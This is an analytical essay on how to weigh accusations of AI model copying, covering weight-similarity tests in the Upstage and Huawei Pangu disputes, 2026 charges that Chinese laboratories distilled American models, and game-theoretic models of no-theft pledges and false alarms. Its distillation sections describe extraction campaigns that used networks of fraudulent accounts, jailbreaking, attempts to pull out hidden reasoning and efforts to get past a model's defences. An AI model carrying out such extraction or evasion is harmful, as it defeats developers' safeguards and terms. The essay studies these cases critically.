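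Ko's evidence therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that Upstage had copied GLM should still have thought so after seeing the 96.8% figure. Ko could have discovered this by running the same comparison on a model he knew was unrelated to GLM.

The corrected figure removes the evidence for copying but does not prove that Upstage trained its model independently. In its own reanalysis, Sionic AI called this test insufficient to show whether one model was derived from the other. A company that had copied the rest of a model could reset or retrain 400,000 normalisation weights fairly easily, and a match in so few weights would be little evidence that the others were copied. Upstage's training record was stronger evidence that it had trained the model itself.

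Kim overreached too. Digital Today reported his argument that because the weights in question made up only 0.0004% of Solar Open, the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. But 0.0004% was only the share Ko had compared in this way, so it isn't evidence about the rest. KoreaTechDesk then reported the 0.0004% as the share of Solar Open's weights that matched GLM's.

### Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE

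Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, said of the Solar case that cosine similarity alone cannot establish plagiarism, and that investigators should also compare how the weights vary and are distributed. A group calling itself the Honest AGI Community had tried a roughly similar test six months earlier, in an accusation against the Chinese company Huawei that remains unresolved.

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the 72 billion weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE. Within days, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The paper claimed that Huawei had made Pangu by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, which means building a larger model around a smaller one's trained weights and then training it further. It names six authors but gives no employer or university for them, and press reports treated it as anonymous.

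The test uses the attention weights, which determine how a model relates the words in a text. Each layer has four tables of these weights. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each table, which gave them four curves running from the model's first layer to its last. They correlated Pangu's curves with Qwen's. The four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

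This method avoids Ko's mistake by subtracting each curve's mean. It also avoids normalisation weights, which Yoon and colleagues considered too easy to manipulate. They tested the method on models with a known parent, including a Qwen model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller one, and found that parent and child had similar curves.

Zhang (2025) reported in *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* that some Chinese commentators objected that standard deviations are not enough to establish that two models are similar. A standard deviation measures how spread out a table's numbers are but ignores their order, so shuffling the numbers within each table would ruin the model without changing its score. The baseline is also uncertain. Models within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9 when compared with one another. If any pair near 0.9 came from separate training runs, similar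 training methods alone can produce a score almost as high as Pangu's.

The method has since performed better than this criticism suggests. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) compared several weight tests on a standard benchmark. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs, the Honest AGI method caught 99.2% of related ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 99. If those error rates applied to Pangu, a positive result would raise a 5% suspicion to about 84%. But Yoon and colleagues say Pangu was scaled up from a smaller model, and Zhang and Goldstein note that the benchmark has no such models. Yoon and colleagues also did not fix a threshold in advance. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among "models of unclear origin".

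The paper suggested that Huawei had fabricated parts of its technical report and that the model's main contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct". Its statistics fell well short of supporting either claim, and a correlation between two sets of weights can't show what anyone knew.

Huawei's research arm, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the charge on 5 July, saying it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had not continued training another company's model. Critics had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Pangu's code. *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025) quotes Huawei's explanation that it had used "portions of open-source code" from other models and marked their copyright. The notice is consistent with that explanation and is weak evidence that Huawei also used Alibaba's weights.

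Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* reports that an anonymous author claiming to be a Huawei employee then alleged on GitHub that the company had used other firms' models to catch up with rivals such as DeepSeek. A real insider's account would be a different kind of evidence from a similarity score and could make the charge much more credible. But the public couldn't tell whether the author worked at Huawei, had seen the training, or was elaborating on the paper.

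Alibaba might have been able to help settle the matter, but it had not commented by 7 July. The group's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* noted that an archived copy survived. Nobody publicly explained what, if anything, was wrong with the analysis, so its deletion did not amount to a withdrawal. DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* reported that the head of Noah's Ark Lab left Huawei in March 2026. His departure brought the dispute back into the news but is not evidence for either side.

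### Why one dispute ended and the other didn't

In both cases, outsiders could download the two models and repeat the accuser's calculation. This helped quickly in the Solar case, where a machine learning researcher at the technology company Kakao posted that Solar Open did not derive from GLM. Ko's method had a simple flaw that anyone could demonstrate with a third model. The Pangu result was harder to dismiss and may be correct, so a lack of openness may not be the only reason that dispute continued.

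Upstage also had a complete training record and good reason to show it, because the ministry that funded the model had made such a record part of its originality test and could have removed Upstage from the programme. Huawei answered with a statement about how it had trained Pangu, and no funder with a similar rule asked it for proof. Ko also had more reason to correct a mistake than the Honest AGI group did, because he was a known chief executive and had more of a reputation to lose.

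Two rival states might have none of these advantages. The suspect model might be secret, and the accuser might classify its method. No ministry funds both sides or can penalise the one that lies. An innocent laboratory could still have kept its training logs, but it could hardly show them on a live stream without revealing to rivals how it trained the model. If a government accused a foreign company of copying a commercial open-weight model and published its method, however, researchers anywhere could check for a mistake like Ko's.

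## The 2026 distillation charges against Chinese laboratories

The charges that American companies and officials made against Chinese laboratories in 2026 are harder to check than those against Upstage and Huawei, because they rest mostly on account logs and government information that the accusers kept private. Most of them allege distillation through fraudulent accounts, which may or may not count as theft. Nobody has shown these charges to be false, and some are probably true, but the disputes over them still show how people react when they can't inspect the evidence.

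### What Anthropic published

According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI told the House committee on China in February that it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill" American models. The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, treated the matter as settled. According to NDTV, he said Chinese companies would keep exploiting American models, "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

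Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave more detail later that month, accusing three laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly used resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one Anthropic closes.

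| Laboratory | Exchanges | Share of total | Anthropic's stated grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Under 1% | Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

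DeepSeek was the best known of the three, but it accounted for less than one exchange in a hundred.

These would be good grounds for a charge if Anthropic described them accurately, but it didn't publish the logs. It did publish a sample prompt for making Claude act as an expert data analyst, and said it had seen variations of this prompt tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Heavy, repetitive use can be innocent, but an ordinary customer has little reason to spread it over hundreds of accounts, so the evidence of coordination matters more than the prompt. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which is weaker evidence because many ordinary customers also switch quickly.

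The resellers make the exchanges harder to count. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic had to separate the two before counting, and outsiders can't tell how well it did so. A mistake could have inflated a total or assigned some traffic to the wrong laboratory, but it is unlikely to account for all of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges.

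Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It competes with the laboratories it named. It has also long supported American controls on exporting advanced chips, and it argued in the same post that distillation strengthened the case for them. This is a reason to check its figures, but it doesn't make them wrong.

Other companies' findings give the charges some support. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released information about distillation by Chinese firms, and called Anthropic's report the most detailed. Each company monitors its own service, so agreement among the three is better evidence than several reports from one company.

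Outsiders can verify little from the totals in Anthropic's later accusations. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware. In a threat report on 10 September, it attributed to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges between May and July and more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The two sets of figures may be compatible. Traffic may have surged after the June letter, since Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) puts its peak at almost three million exchanges a day. Alternatively, Anthropic may have found more of the traffic or grouped the accounts differently. Outsiders would need the logs to tell which explanation is right.

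The September report also attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot from May to July, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million to Zhipu (Z.ai). For Alibaba, Anthropic relied partly on one fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that all the accounts shared this instruction, which let Anthropic treat them as a single coordinated effort. But a shared instruction only connects the accounts to one another, and tying them to Alibaba takes other evidence, such as payments or network addresses.

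### What the American government published

On 23 April, Kratsios issued the White House memorandum on distillation. He wrote that the government had "information indicating" that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running the campaigns, but he named no company. He promised that the government would share what it knew with American AI companies. In a post on X, he added that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxies and jailbreaking techniques, but he published nothing that would let readers check this. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, but published nothing to refute it.

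Some press coverage overstated the charge. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) said the foreign entities were "cracking into the United States's networks", which sounds like weight theft. But Kratsios had described people using disguised accounts to get answers from models. Axios' headline, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), also presented China itself as the accused, although the memorandum blamed entities based there.

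The joint advisory of 8 September from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was much more specific. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies also said which American models each company had targeted, which skills it wanted, and how it had disguised its requests.

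Specific charges are easier to check, and one of these raises a question about timing. According to SecureWorld, the agencies said that DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of its V3 and R1 models and targeted models including Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those four was released. The charge makes sense if the agencies meant later versions of V3 and R1, or if the original models learned only from the older GPT-4 variants that are also on the list. But a reader who took the charge as an explanation of DeepSeek's first success would be wrong about most of the listed models.

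The advisory is also less independent of Anthropic's reports than it looks. The agencies repeated that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and they cited industry disclosures about networks of tens of thousands of accounts. They may also have had their own intelligence, but a reader can't tell how much, and so can't safely treat Anthropic's reports and the advisory as independent evidence.

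The agencies added that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies offered this as an inference and presented no direct evidence that the state had directed anything. Under a pledge worded like the 2015 understanding, awareness alone wouldn't be a breach, because that understanding only barred each government from conducting or knowingly supporting the theft.

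*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. It found that Chinese officials were promoting distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the government documents contained no instructions for companies to distil American models. A ministry could easily know that Chinese companies practise distillation without knowing that they open accounts under false names.

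The same investigation found distillation that Chinese researchers had described openly. In a 2025 paper, an Alibaba team described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for small Qwen models. Anyone can read that paper, so it is better public evidence that Alibaba distilled an American model than any count of exchanges. But it is not evidence of fraudulent accounts, which are the more serious part of the charge.

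### Did Moonshot distil Fable for Kimi K3?

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Kratsios wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop it. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that Moonshot had also built an internal platform for switching between access methods to avoid detection. He also accused the company of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible.

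People heard three claims in this charge: that Moonshot queried Fable, that it trained K3 on the answers, and that those answers explain why K3 is so good. Kratsios stated the first two fairly directly and left his audience to infer the third. Each claim depends on the one before it, so all three together are less certain than any one alone. Being 80% sure of all three requires being about 93% sure at each step, because 0.93³ is about 0.80.

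Moonshot probably did collect answers from Claude models. Anthropic reported this twice, and OpenAI separately linked people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story carried by The Business Times, a person familiar with Moonshot said that training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had become harder to get, so the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta. The source is anonymous but doesn't appear to be one of the accusers, and the remark implies that Moonshot had been getting such data before.

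Whether Moonshot queried Fable in particular is less clear. Kratsios and the three agencies say it did, but in Infobae's account of the September report, Anthropic described Moonshot forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude, mostly to the Opus model. Anthropic also said that Zhipu had tried Fable and given up because Fable's defences were harder to get past. But Zhipu was after Fable's hacking skills, which Anthropic had particular reason to protect, so its failure is weak evidence about whether Moonshot could get answers to coding questions.

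The timing doesn't rule out that Moonshot queried Fable 5, which had returned to service only 15 days before K3's launch on 16 July. At the average rate Anthropic reported for all of Moonshot's traffic from May to July, about 250,000 exchanges a day, Moonshot would have collected some 3.8 million exchanges in that time. Useful training sets can be far smaller. Reuters describes a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples and used them to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights.

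The fifteen-day period matters more for the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on the answers. Developers give a model its basic abilities in pretraining, which takes a great deal of computing power, and refine its skills in post-training. Moonshot could hardly have pretrained a model with 2.8 trillion weights in two weeks. It could have used any Fable answers collected in that period only in the last rounds of post-training, or to test or grade a nearly finished model. Kratsios's wording covers even such a small role. Moonshot would have had more time to use answers from before Fable's interruption, but the commentator who said that it was already evaluating K3 internally by April or May would presumably give the same reply about those.

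The public evidence that K3 was trained on Claude's outputs comes from K3's answers. Soon after the launch, a screenshot circulated in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then analysed many of K3's answers statistically. The Insider reports that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. A count is much better evidence than a single screenshot, which somebody may have faked or picked from hundreds of attempts.

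But models can pick up the wrong name from web text, and Greenblatt's count can't separate Fable from other Claude models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot had already held 3.4 million exchanges with Claude by February, and K3 would give the name just as readily if it had learned it from those. So the count may raise the probability that K3 trained on some Claude output, but it is probably little evidence that the output came from Fable rather than an older Claude model.

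Anthropic's September report suggests that some of the answers may instead have come from Claude itself. If Moonshot was secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude, a person who asked Kimi for its name could have received a truthful answer. Anthropic counted about 300,000 forwarded requests in one ten-day period, but nobody has shown that these included the questions behind the screenshot or the count. Forwarding would be serious misconduct in its own right, and it would also have given Moonshot answers to train on. Still, anyone using K3's self-identification as evidence has to rule out this explanation.

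Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, in a file of 1.56 terabytes according to Willison (2026). An examiner can now run the model on separate hardware, where no requests go to Claude. If K3 still calls itself Claude about as often, forwarding requests to Claude isn't the explanation, though older Claude outputs and web text remain possible explanations.

The weights alone can't settle the rest of the dispute, because Anthropic keeps Fable's private and a distilled model's weights needn't resemble its teacher's anyway. Anthropic could run a better test than any outsider, because it has the answers that Fable sent to the accounts it attributes to Moonshot. It could have Fable answer the same prompts again, then measure the probability K3 assigns to each set of answers. Since both sets would come from the same model and prompts, ordinary resemblance between K3 and Fable couldn't explain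 a difference. If K3 consistently assigned higher probability to the answers sent to those accounts, it was very probably trained on them. A negative result would be weaker evidence, since Moonshot could have rewritten the answers before training on them.

The claim that Fable explains K3's ability has the weakest support. The Insider reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks and trailed Fable 5. A model distilled from Fable might well get these results, but so might a strong model that Moonshot built without it. Kratsios's own charge about chips suggests a competing explanation, because a company with many advanced Nvidia chips can train a better model whether or not it distils another company's.

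Moonshot's denial is also mainly about this claim. It told China's National Business Daily in July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. That could be true even if Moonshot had also trained K3 on a few thousand Fable answers, so the denial does little to establish whether Moonshot queried Fable or used its answers. Only Moonshot could test the explanation directly, by retraining K3 without the disputed answers and comparing the two versions, and this would be very expensive.

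People with access to more information than the public also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### From the sanctions threat to the chip rule

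Congress had begun to respond to distillation campaigns before the K3 charge. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the House committee's bill would require official assessments of these campaigns, create a public list of those responsible, and authorise sanctions against them. Existing export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted when Anthropic asked the government for help against Alibaba in June.

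A few days before Kratsios's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could sanction Chinese developers if proof emerged that they had copied American models. The day after the post, Bessent wrote that when firms' distillation crossed the line into theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Companies on the Entity List can't buy controlled American technology without a licence. Bessent didn't explain what would count as proof or who would assess it, so an accused laboratory couldn't know what evidence might clear it.

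Commerce Department officials also raised the matter privately with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July, saying that some collection of American models' outputs could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to the American official who described the exchange to Reuters.

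On 27 July, Beijing responded by accusing American firms of distilling Chinese models. American companies do build on Chinese models, some with permission. When reports spread in March that the American company Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's Kimi team said Cursor was using it under an authorised commercial partnership. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so Beijing would have to show that a particular company had broken its licence, just as Washington has to show more than distillation.

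In September, after months of charges, Beijing promised countermeasures. Washington and Beijing still agreed that month to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, but the charges may have made the talks harder. Reuters described distillation as a source of friction before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, where Trump and Xi expected to meet. The two countries were also arguing about chips and trade, and nobody outside the talks can say how much of the friction came from distillation.

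In the autumn, the accused laboratories began to fall behind schedule. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but didn't. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and another said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. If so, both laboratories had relied on American models to some extent, which supports the general charge but doesn't show that K3 depended on Fable.

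The delay also came from blocking access, which Anthropic and OpenAI could have done without naming a laboratory. Publicity may have helped a little by encouraging companies to share information. The Insider reports that in April, two months after Anthropic's first report, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing data about copying attempts, though they might have done so without the publicity.

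The agencies' advisory recommended that companies give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, for example by reducing the depth of the model's reasoning. SecureWorld warns that a legitimate customer with heavy traffic can show the same signs as a distiller. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse service without being told of an accusation they could contest.

The dispute probably did cause one change in China. Chinese developers asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, and a person familiar with those discussions told Reuters that the developers were worried about the growing political sensitivity of distillation. That is only one anonymous account, but an accuser who wanted laboratories to be more careful could count the change as a small success.

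The Commerce Department's November rule is much harder to attribute. Since 19 November, certain data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to provide companies headquartered in China with advanced computing power above roughly the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. In guidance on 1 December, the department gave some existing providers until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from six months to a year or more and delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027.

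The distillation charges may have helped build support for the rule. Anthropic had argued in February that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* urged the White House to address that connection. But the United States had been restricting chip sales to China since 2022, and the new rule closes a way of using Nvidia chips without importing them. Washington would have had reason to do that even if no Chinese laboratory had distilled Claude. The rule also applies whether or not a company has distilled anything, so a Chinese laboratory that trained its models entirely on its own data would need licensed data centres just as Moonshot would.

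## How mistaken charges can end a pledge and speed up a race

There was no pledge on AI models for the American charges of 2026 to end. If there had been, each charge, true or false, would have put future years of cooperation at risk. The rule for a single suspicion includes this damage in F, the harm from a mistaken charge, but takes its size as given. A repeated game between two states shows how the damage depends on the accuser's error rates, and how those rates affect the temptation to steal.

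### What a pledge is worth when mistakes can end it

Suppose two states have made a no-theft pledge, and one of them, the partner, is deciding whether to keep it. In each round, which might be a year, the pledge gives the partner a benefit of 1, perhaps because its own laboratories are safer from theft. Stealing a model adds a one-time gain, *g*. After each round, the other state makes a public charge with probability *d* if the partner stole and *a* if it didn't. A charge ends the pledge permanently, and the partner gets 0 in every later round. The partner values a benefit one round away at 90% of the same benefit now, so its discount factor is 0.9.

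Let *V* be the value of the pledge to a partner that always complies. It gets 1 now, and with probability 1 − *a* the pledge survives and is worth *V* again in the next round:

*V* = 1 + 0.9(1 − *a*)*V*, so *V* = 1 / (1 − 0.9(1 − *a*)).

With no false alarms, *V* would be 10. A partner that steals once and then goes back to complying gains *g*, but the chance that the pledge survives the round falls from 1 − *a* to 1 − *d*. It does at least as well by complying if

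*g* ≤ 0.9(*d* − *a*)*V*.

False alarms weaken deterrence by shrinking *d* − *a*. In repeated play, they also weaken it by shrinking *V*, which a charge destroys.

| | *d* | *a* | Value of the pledge (*V*) | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate threshold | 50% | 5% | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| Strict threshold | 30% | 1% | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| Unreliable evidence | 50% | 30% | 2.7 | 0.5 |

If a theft would gain the partner 2, both thresholds deter it, but the strict one is better because it makes the pledge worth a third more. Under the strict threshold, a pledge that both states keep lasts 100 rounds on average before a mistaken charge ends it, compared with 20 under the moderate one. If a theft would gain 2.6, only the moderate threshold deters it. Under the strict one, the partner does better by stealing every round until it is caught, which takes about three rounds on average. The accuser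 should therefore choose the strictest threshold that still deters theft, but it has to estimate what a stolen model is worth to the partner to find that threshold.

With the unreliable evidence, a partner that never steals can still expect to be wrongly accused within three or four rounds. It therefore has little to lose by stealing, and the pledge deters almost no theft.

So far only one state has been watching the other, but in a real pledge both would watch, and either could end it by mistake. If both make errors independently and at the same rates, the moderate threshold gives a value of 5.3 and deters gains up to 2.0, while the strict one gives 8.5 and deters gains up to 2.2. The strict threshold is now better on both measures, because a partner has more to lose when neither side is likely to end the pledge by accident. These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the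 ranking again, but they show that demanding more evidence doesn't always weaken deterrence.

### Suspending the pledge without proof of guilt

Ending a pledge forever after one charge is harsh. Suppose instead that a charge suspends it for three rounds, after which both states resume it. With the moderate threshold and one state watching, the value becomes

*V* = 1 + 0.9[(1 − *a*)*V* + *a* × 0.9³*V*] = 8.9.

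A mistaken charge now does much less damage, but a correct charge is also a weaker punishment. The partner loses only 27% of *V* (1 − 0.9³), so the largest gain that the pledge deters falls from 2.8 to about 1.0. To deter a gain of 2, the suspension would have to last ten rounds, and the pledge would then be worth 7.7.

That is still less than the 9.2 from combining the strict threshold with a permanent end. The economist David Pearce argued in 1992 that punishing more often but more mildly generally works less well, because weaker evidence is worse at separating good behaviour from bad (quoted in yyasuda's 2010 blog post *green porter model and aps1986*). A long suspension for strong evidence can therefore be better than a short one for weak evidence, even for an innocent partner.

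It can be rational for a state to suspend a pledge even when it believes its partner is innocent. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows why, using the example of a price-fixing cartel. The firms agree to produce less so that the price stays high. They can't see each other's output, only the market price, which falls if a firm cheats but also if demand is weak. So they agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all spend a fixed number of periods producing as much as they would without the cartel.

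In this model no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that a low price only means weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each firm could overproduce without risk and the cartel would collapse. In Green and Porter's example with weekly price reports, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s.

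Green and Porter argued that price wars, which economists had often taken as a sign that a cartel was failing, could keep it going. By the same reasoning, a no-theft pledge that the two states suspend now and then might be working well. Green and Porter add that the best such cartel gives up some profit in normal times so that it can have fewer and shorter price wars. States could do something similar by spending more to guard their models. This makes theft less tempting, so a stricter threshold for suspending the pledge, or a shorter suspension, is enough to deter it.

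The comparison with a cartel has a serious weakness. Firms in a cartel all see the same price, but in a theft case the accuser usually has logs that the accused has never seen. The accuser could therefore drop the matter without its partner ever learning of the alarm if it thought the partner innocent, or invent an alarm if it wanted to leave the pledge. The two states could get closer to the cartel's position if a body they both trusted received the evidence and reported whether it had passed the agreed threshold.

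### Forgiving mistakes and admitting them

States often respond to each other one move at a time instead of following a fixed rule for suspension. In the simplest version, called tit-for-tat, each state cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move. A single mistake can cause a long feud. If one state wrongly accuses the other and expels its researchers, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and this continues until another mistake happens to break the pattern.

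*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) used tournaments, simulations and mathematical analysis to compare ways of stopping feuds that start by mistake. A generous player sometimes lets an offence pass. If both players let one offence in three pass, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average. A contrite player accepts retaliation for its own mistake without hitting back, so the feud ends after one reply. In the results, generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to mistakes. Against players that had, contrition restored cooperation even faster and didn't invite exploitation.

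However, ignoring some alarms at random works less well than requiring stronger evidence. Suppose the accuser in the pledge game keeps the moderate threshold but ignores half of its alarms at random. The pledge is then worth 8.2 and deters breaking it for gains of up to 1.7, compared with 9.2 and 2.4 under the strict threshold. Both policies lead to fewer charges, but the strict threshold drops mostly weak cases, while random forgiveness drops strong and weak ones alike.

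Contrition depends on a state knowing that it made the mistake, as a player does in the usual version of the game. But a state that makes a mistaken charge believes the charge is true, and would see the other side's retaliation as a second offence. Ko could withdraw his accusation against Upstage within two days because anyone could check it against a third model. A government that wrongly accused a foreign army of running its model might never find out, so it would see no reason to apologise.

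### When the thief could be someone else

The pledge game has only one suspect, but a developer that finds its weights have been copied may suspect several states, criminals or its own staff. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several possible attackers. The defender sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack happened and who was behind it, then decides whether to retaliate. As in the pledge game, each attacker compares its gain with how much attacking raises its own chance of punishment. Fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence in this model.

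With more suspects, the defender can make a third kind of error, blaming the wrong attacker for a real attack. And if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack with less fear of retaliation. Baliga and colleagues give Russia's hacking of the 2018 Winter Olympics as an example. According to American authorities, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to make North Korea, already a notorious hacker, look responsible.

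A state with a reputation for stealing technology is therefore an attractive target for framing. Thefts by a third country that were blamed on it would count as false alarms, even if it kept its pledge. If they raised *a* from 5% to 9% and left *d* unchanged, the pledge in the first row of the table would be worth 5.5 instead of 6.9, and would deter gains up to 2.0 instead of 2.8. Thefts by a country that never signed the pledge could end it even though both signatories were keeping it.

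Baliga and colleagues found two ways that better attribution can backfire. In their first example, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran fails to detect a third of each country's attacks. Every Israeli attack it detects looks Israeli. Of the Saudi attacks it detects, half look Israeli and half are unmistakably Saudi. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%, so when an attack looks Israeli, Iran is 76% sure that Israel did it and retaliates.

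Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi attacks. It can no longer be sure who is behind an attack that looks Saudi, so it stops responding to those, and Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, which reduces Iran's confidence that Israel is behind them to 67%. Iran stops responding to these as well, and both countries attack at every opportunity. Iran would have been better off not detecting the extra attacks.

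The second example has a single attacker, so the defender can't blame the wrong one. An alarm goes off in 75% of cases when there is an attack and 25% of cases when there isn't, so it has a likelihood ratio of 3. The defender needs to be 50% sure of an attack before it retaliates, and the attacker attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. The defender then learns to recognise a snippet of code that only this attacker uses. It finds the snippet in a quarter of attacks, and in those cases it is certain that the attacker was responsible.

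But the defender now expects to find the snippet in some attacks, so an alarm without it is weaker evidence of an attack. Alarms without the snippet follow 50% of attacks and still occur 25% of the time when there is no attack, which lowers their likelihood ratio to 2. The defender retaliates against them less often, and in the model's solution attacks rise from a quarter of opportunities to a third. A developer that planted a mark in its model might have the same problem. If a suspect model didn't show the mark, the developer might hesitate to act on other evidence that it once would have found sufficient.

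As with O'Neill's indicators, these results hold only if the attacker knows what the defender can detect. In both examples, the defender also decides case by case. Baliga and colleagues found that the defender could deter more by committing to a policy in advance, though under the best policy it might respond less often to attacks whose source is especially unclear.

*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019) recommends strong retaliation when the source of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* warns that responding forcefully to every attack risks hitting the wrong party and starting a much larger conflict. But restraint lets some thieves go unpunished. In the early 2000s, hackers took helicopter specifications, Air Force flight-planning software and designs for a Mars orbiter from American military networks. According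 to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, the United States did not retaliate because it had trouble establishing who was responsible.

### Spirals and deterrence

A charge can make the other side behave better or worse, depending partly on how that side interprets it. In the 1970s, the political scientist Robert Jervis described two models that lead to opposite advice. In the spiral model, both states mainly want security, but each sees the other's precautions as threats and responds with more of its own. Punishment makes the cycle worse, and reassurance can stop it. In the deterrence model, one state wants to take whatever it can get and watches for weakness, so reassurance encourages it and firmness stops it.

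A false charge of theft can start a spiral because the accused state knows it is innocent and may assume that the accuser knows this too. The charge then looks like a pretext, perhaps for sanctions that the accuser already wanted. Trager (2010) notes in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that states often respond to perceived hostility by building arms, changing alliances, mobilising troops or striking first. In his model, even diplomatic statements that require no sacrifice can change what states believe about each other's intentions. A public charge of theft could therefore do harm even before any sanctions.

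In the deterrence model, staying silent can also end badly. If the accuser in the pledge game never accused anyone, *d* and *a* would both be zero. The pledge would be worth 10, more than under any other rule, but it would not deter theft, so any partner that could gain from stealing would do so. Thieves who have got away with it once may also conclude that the next theft is safe.

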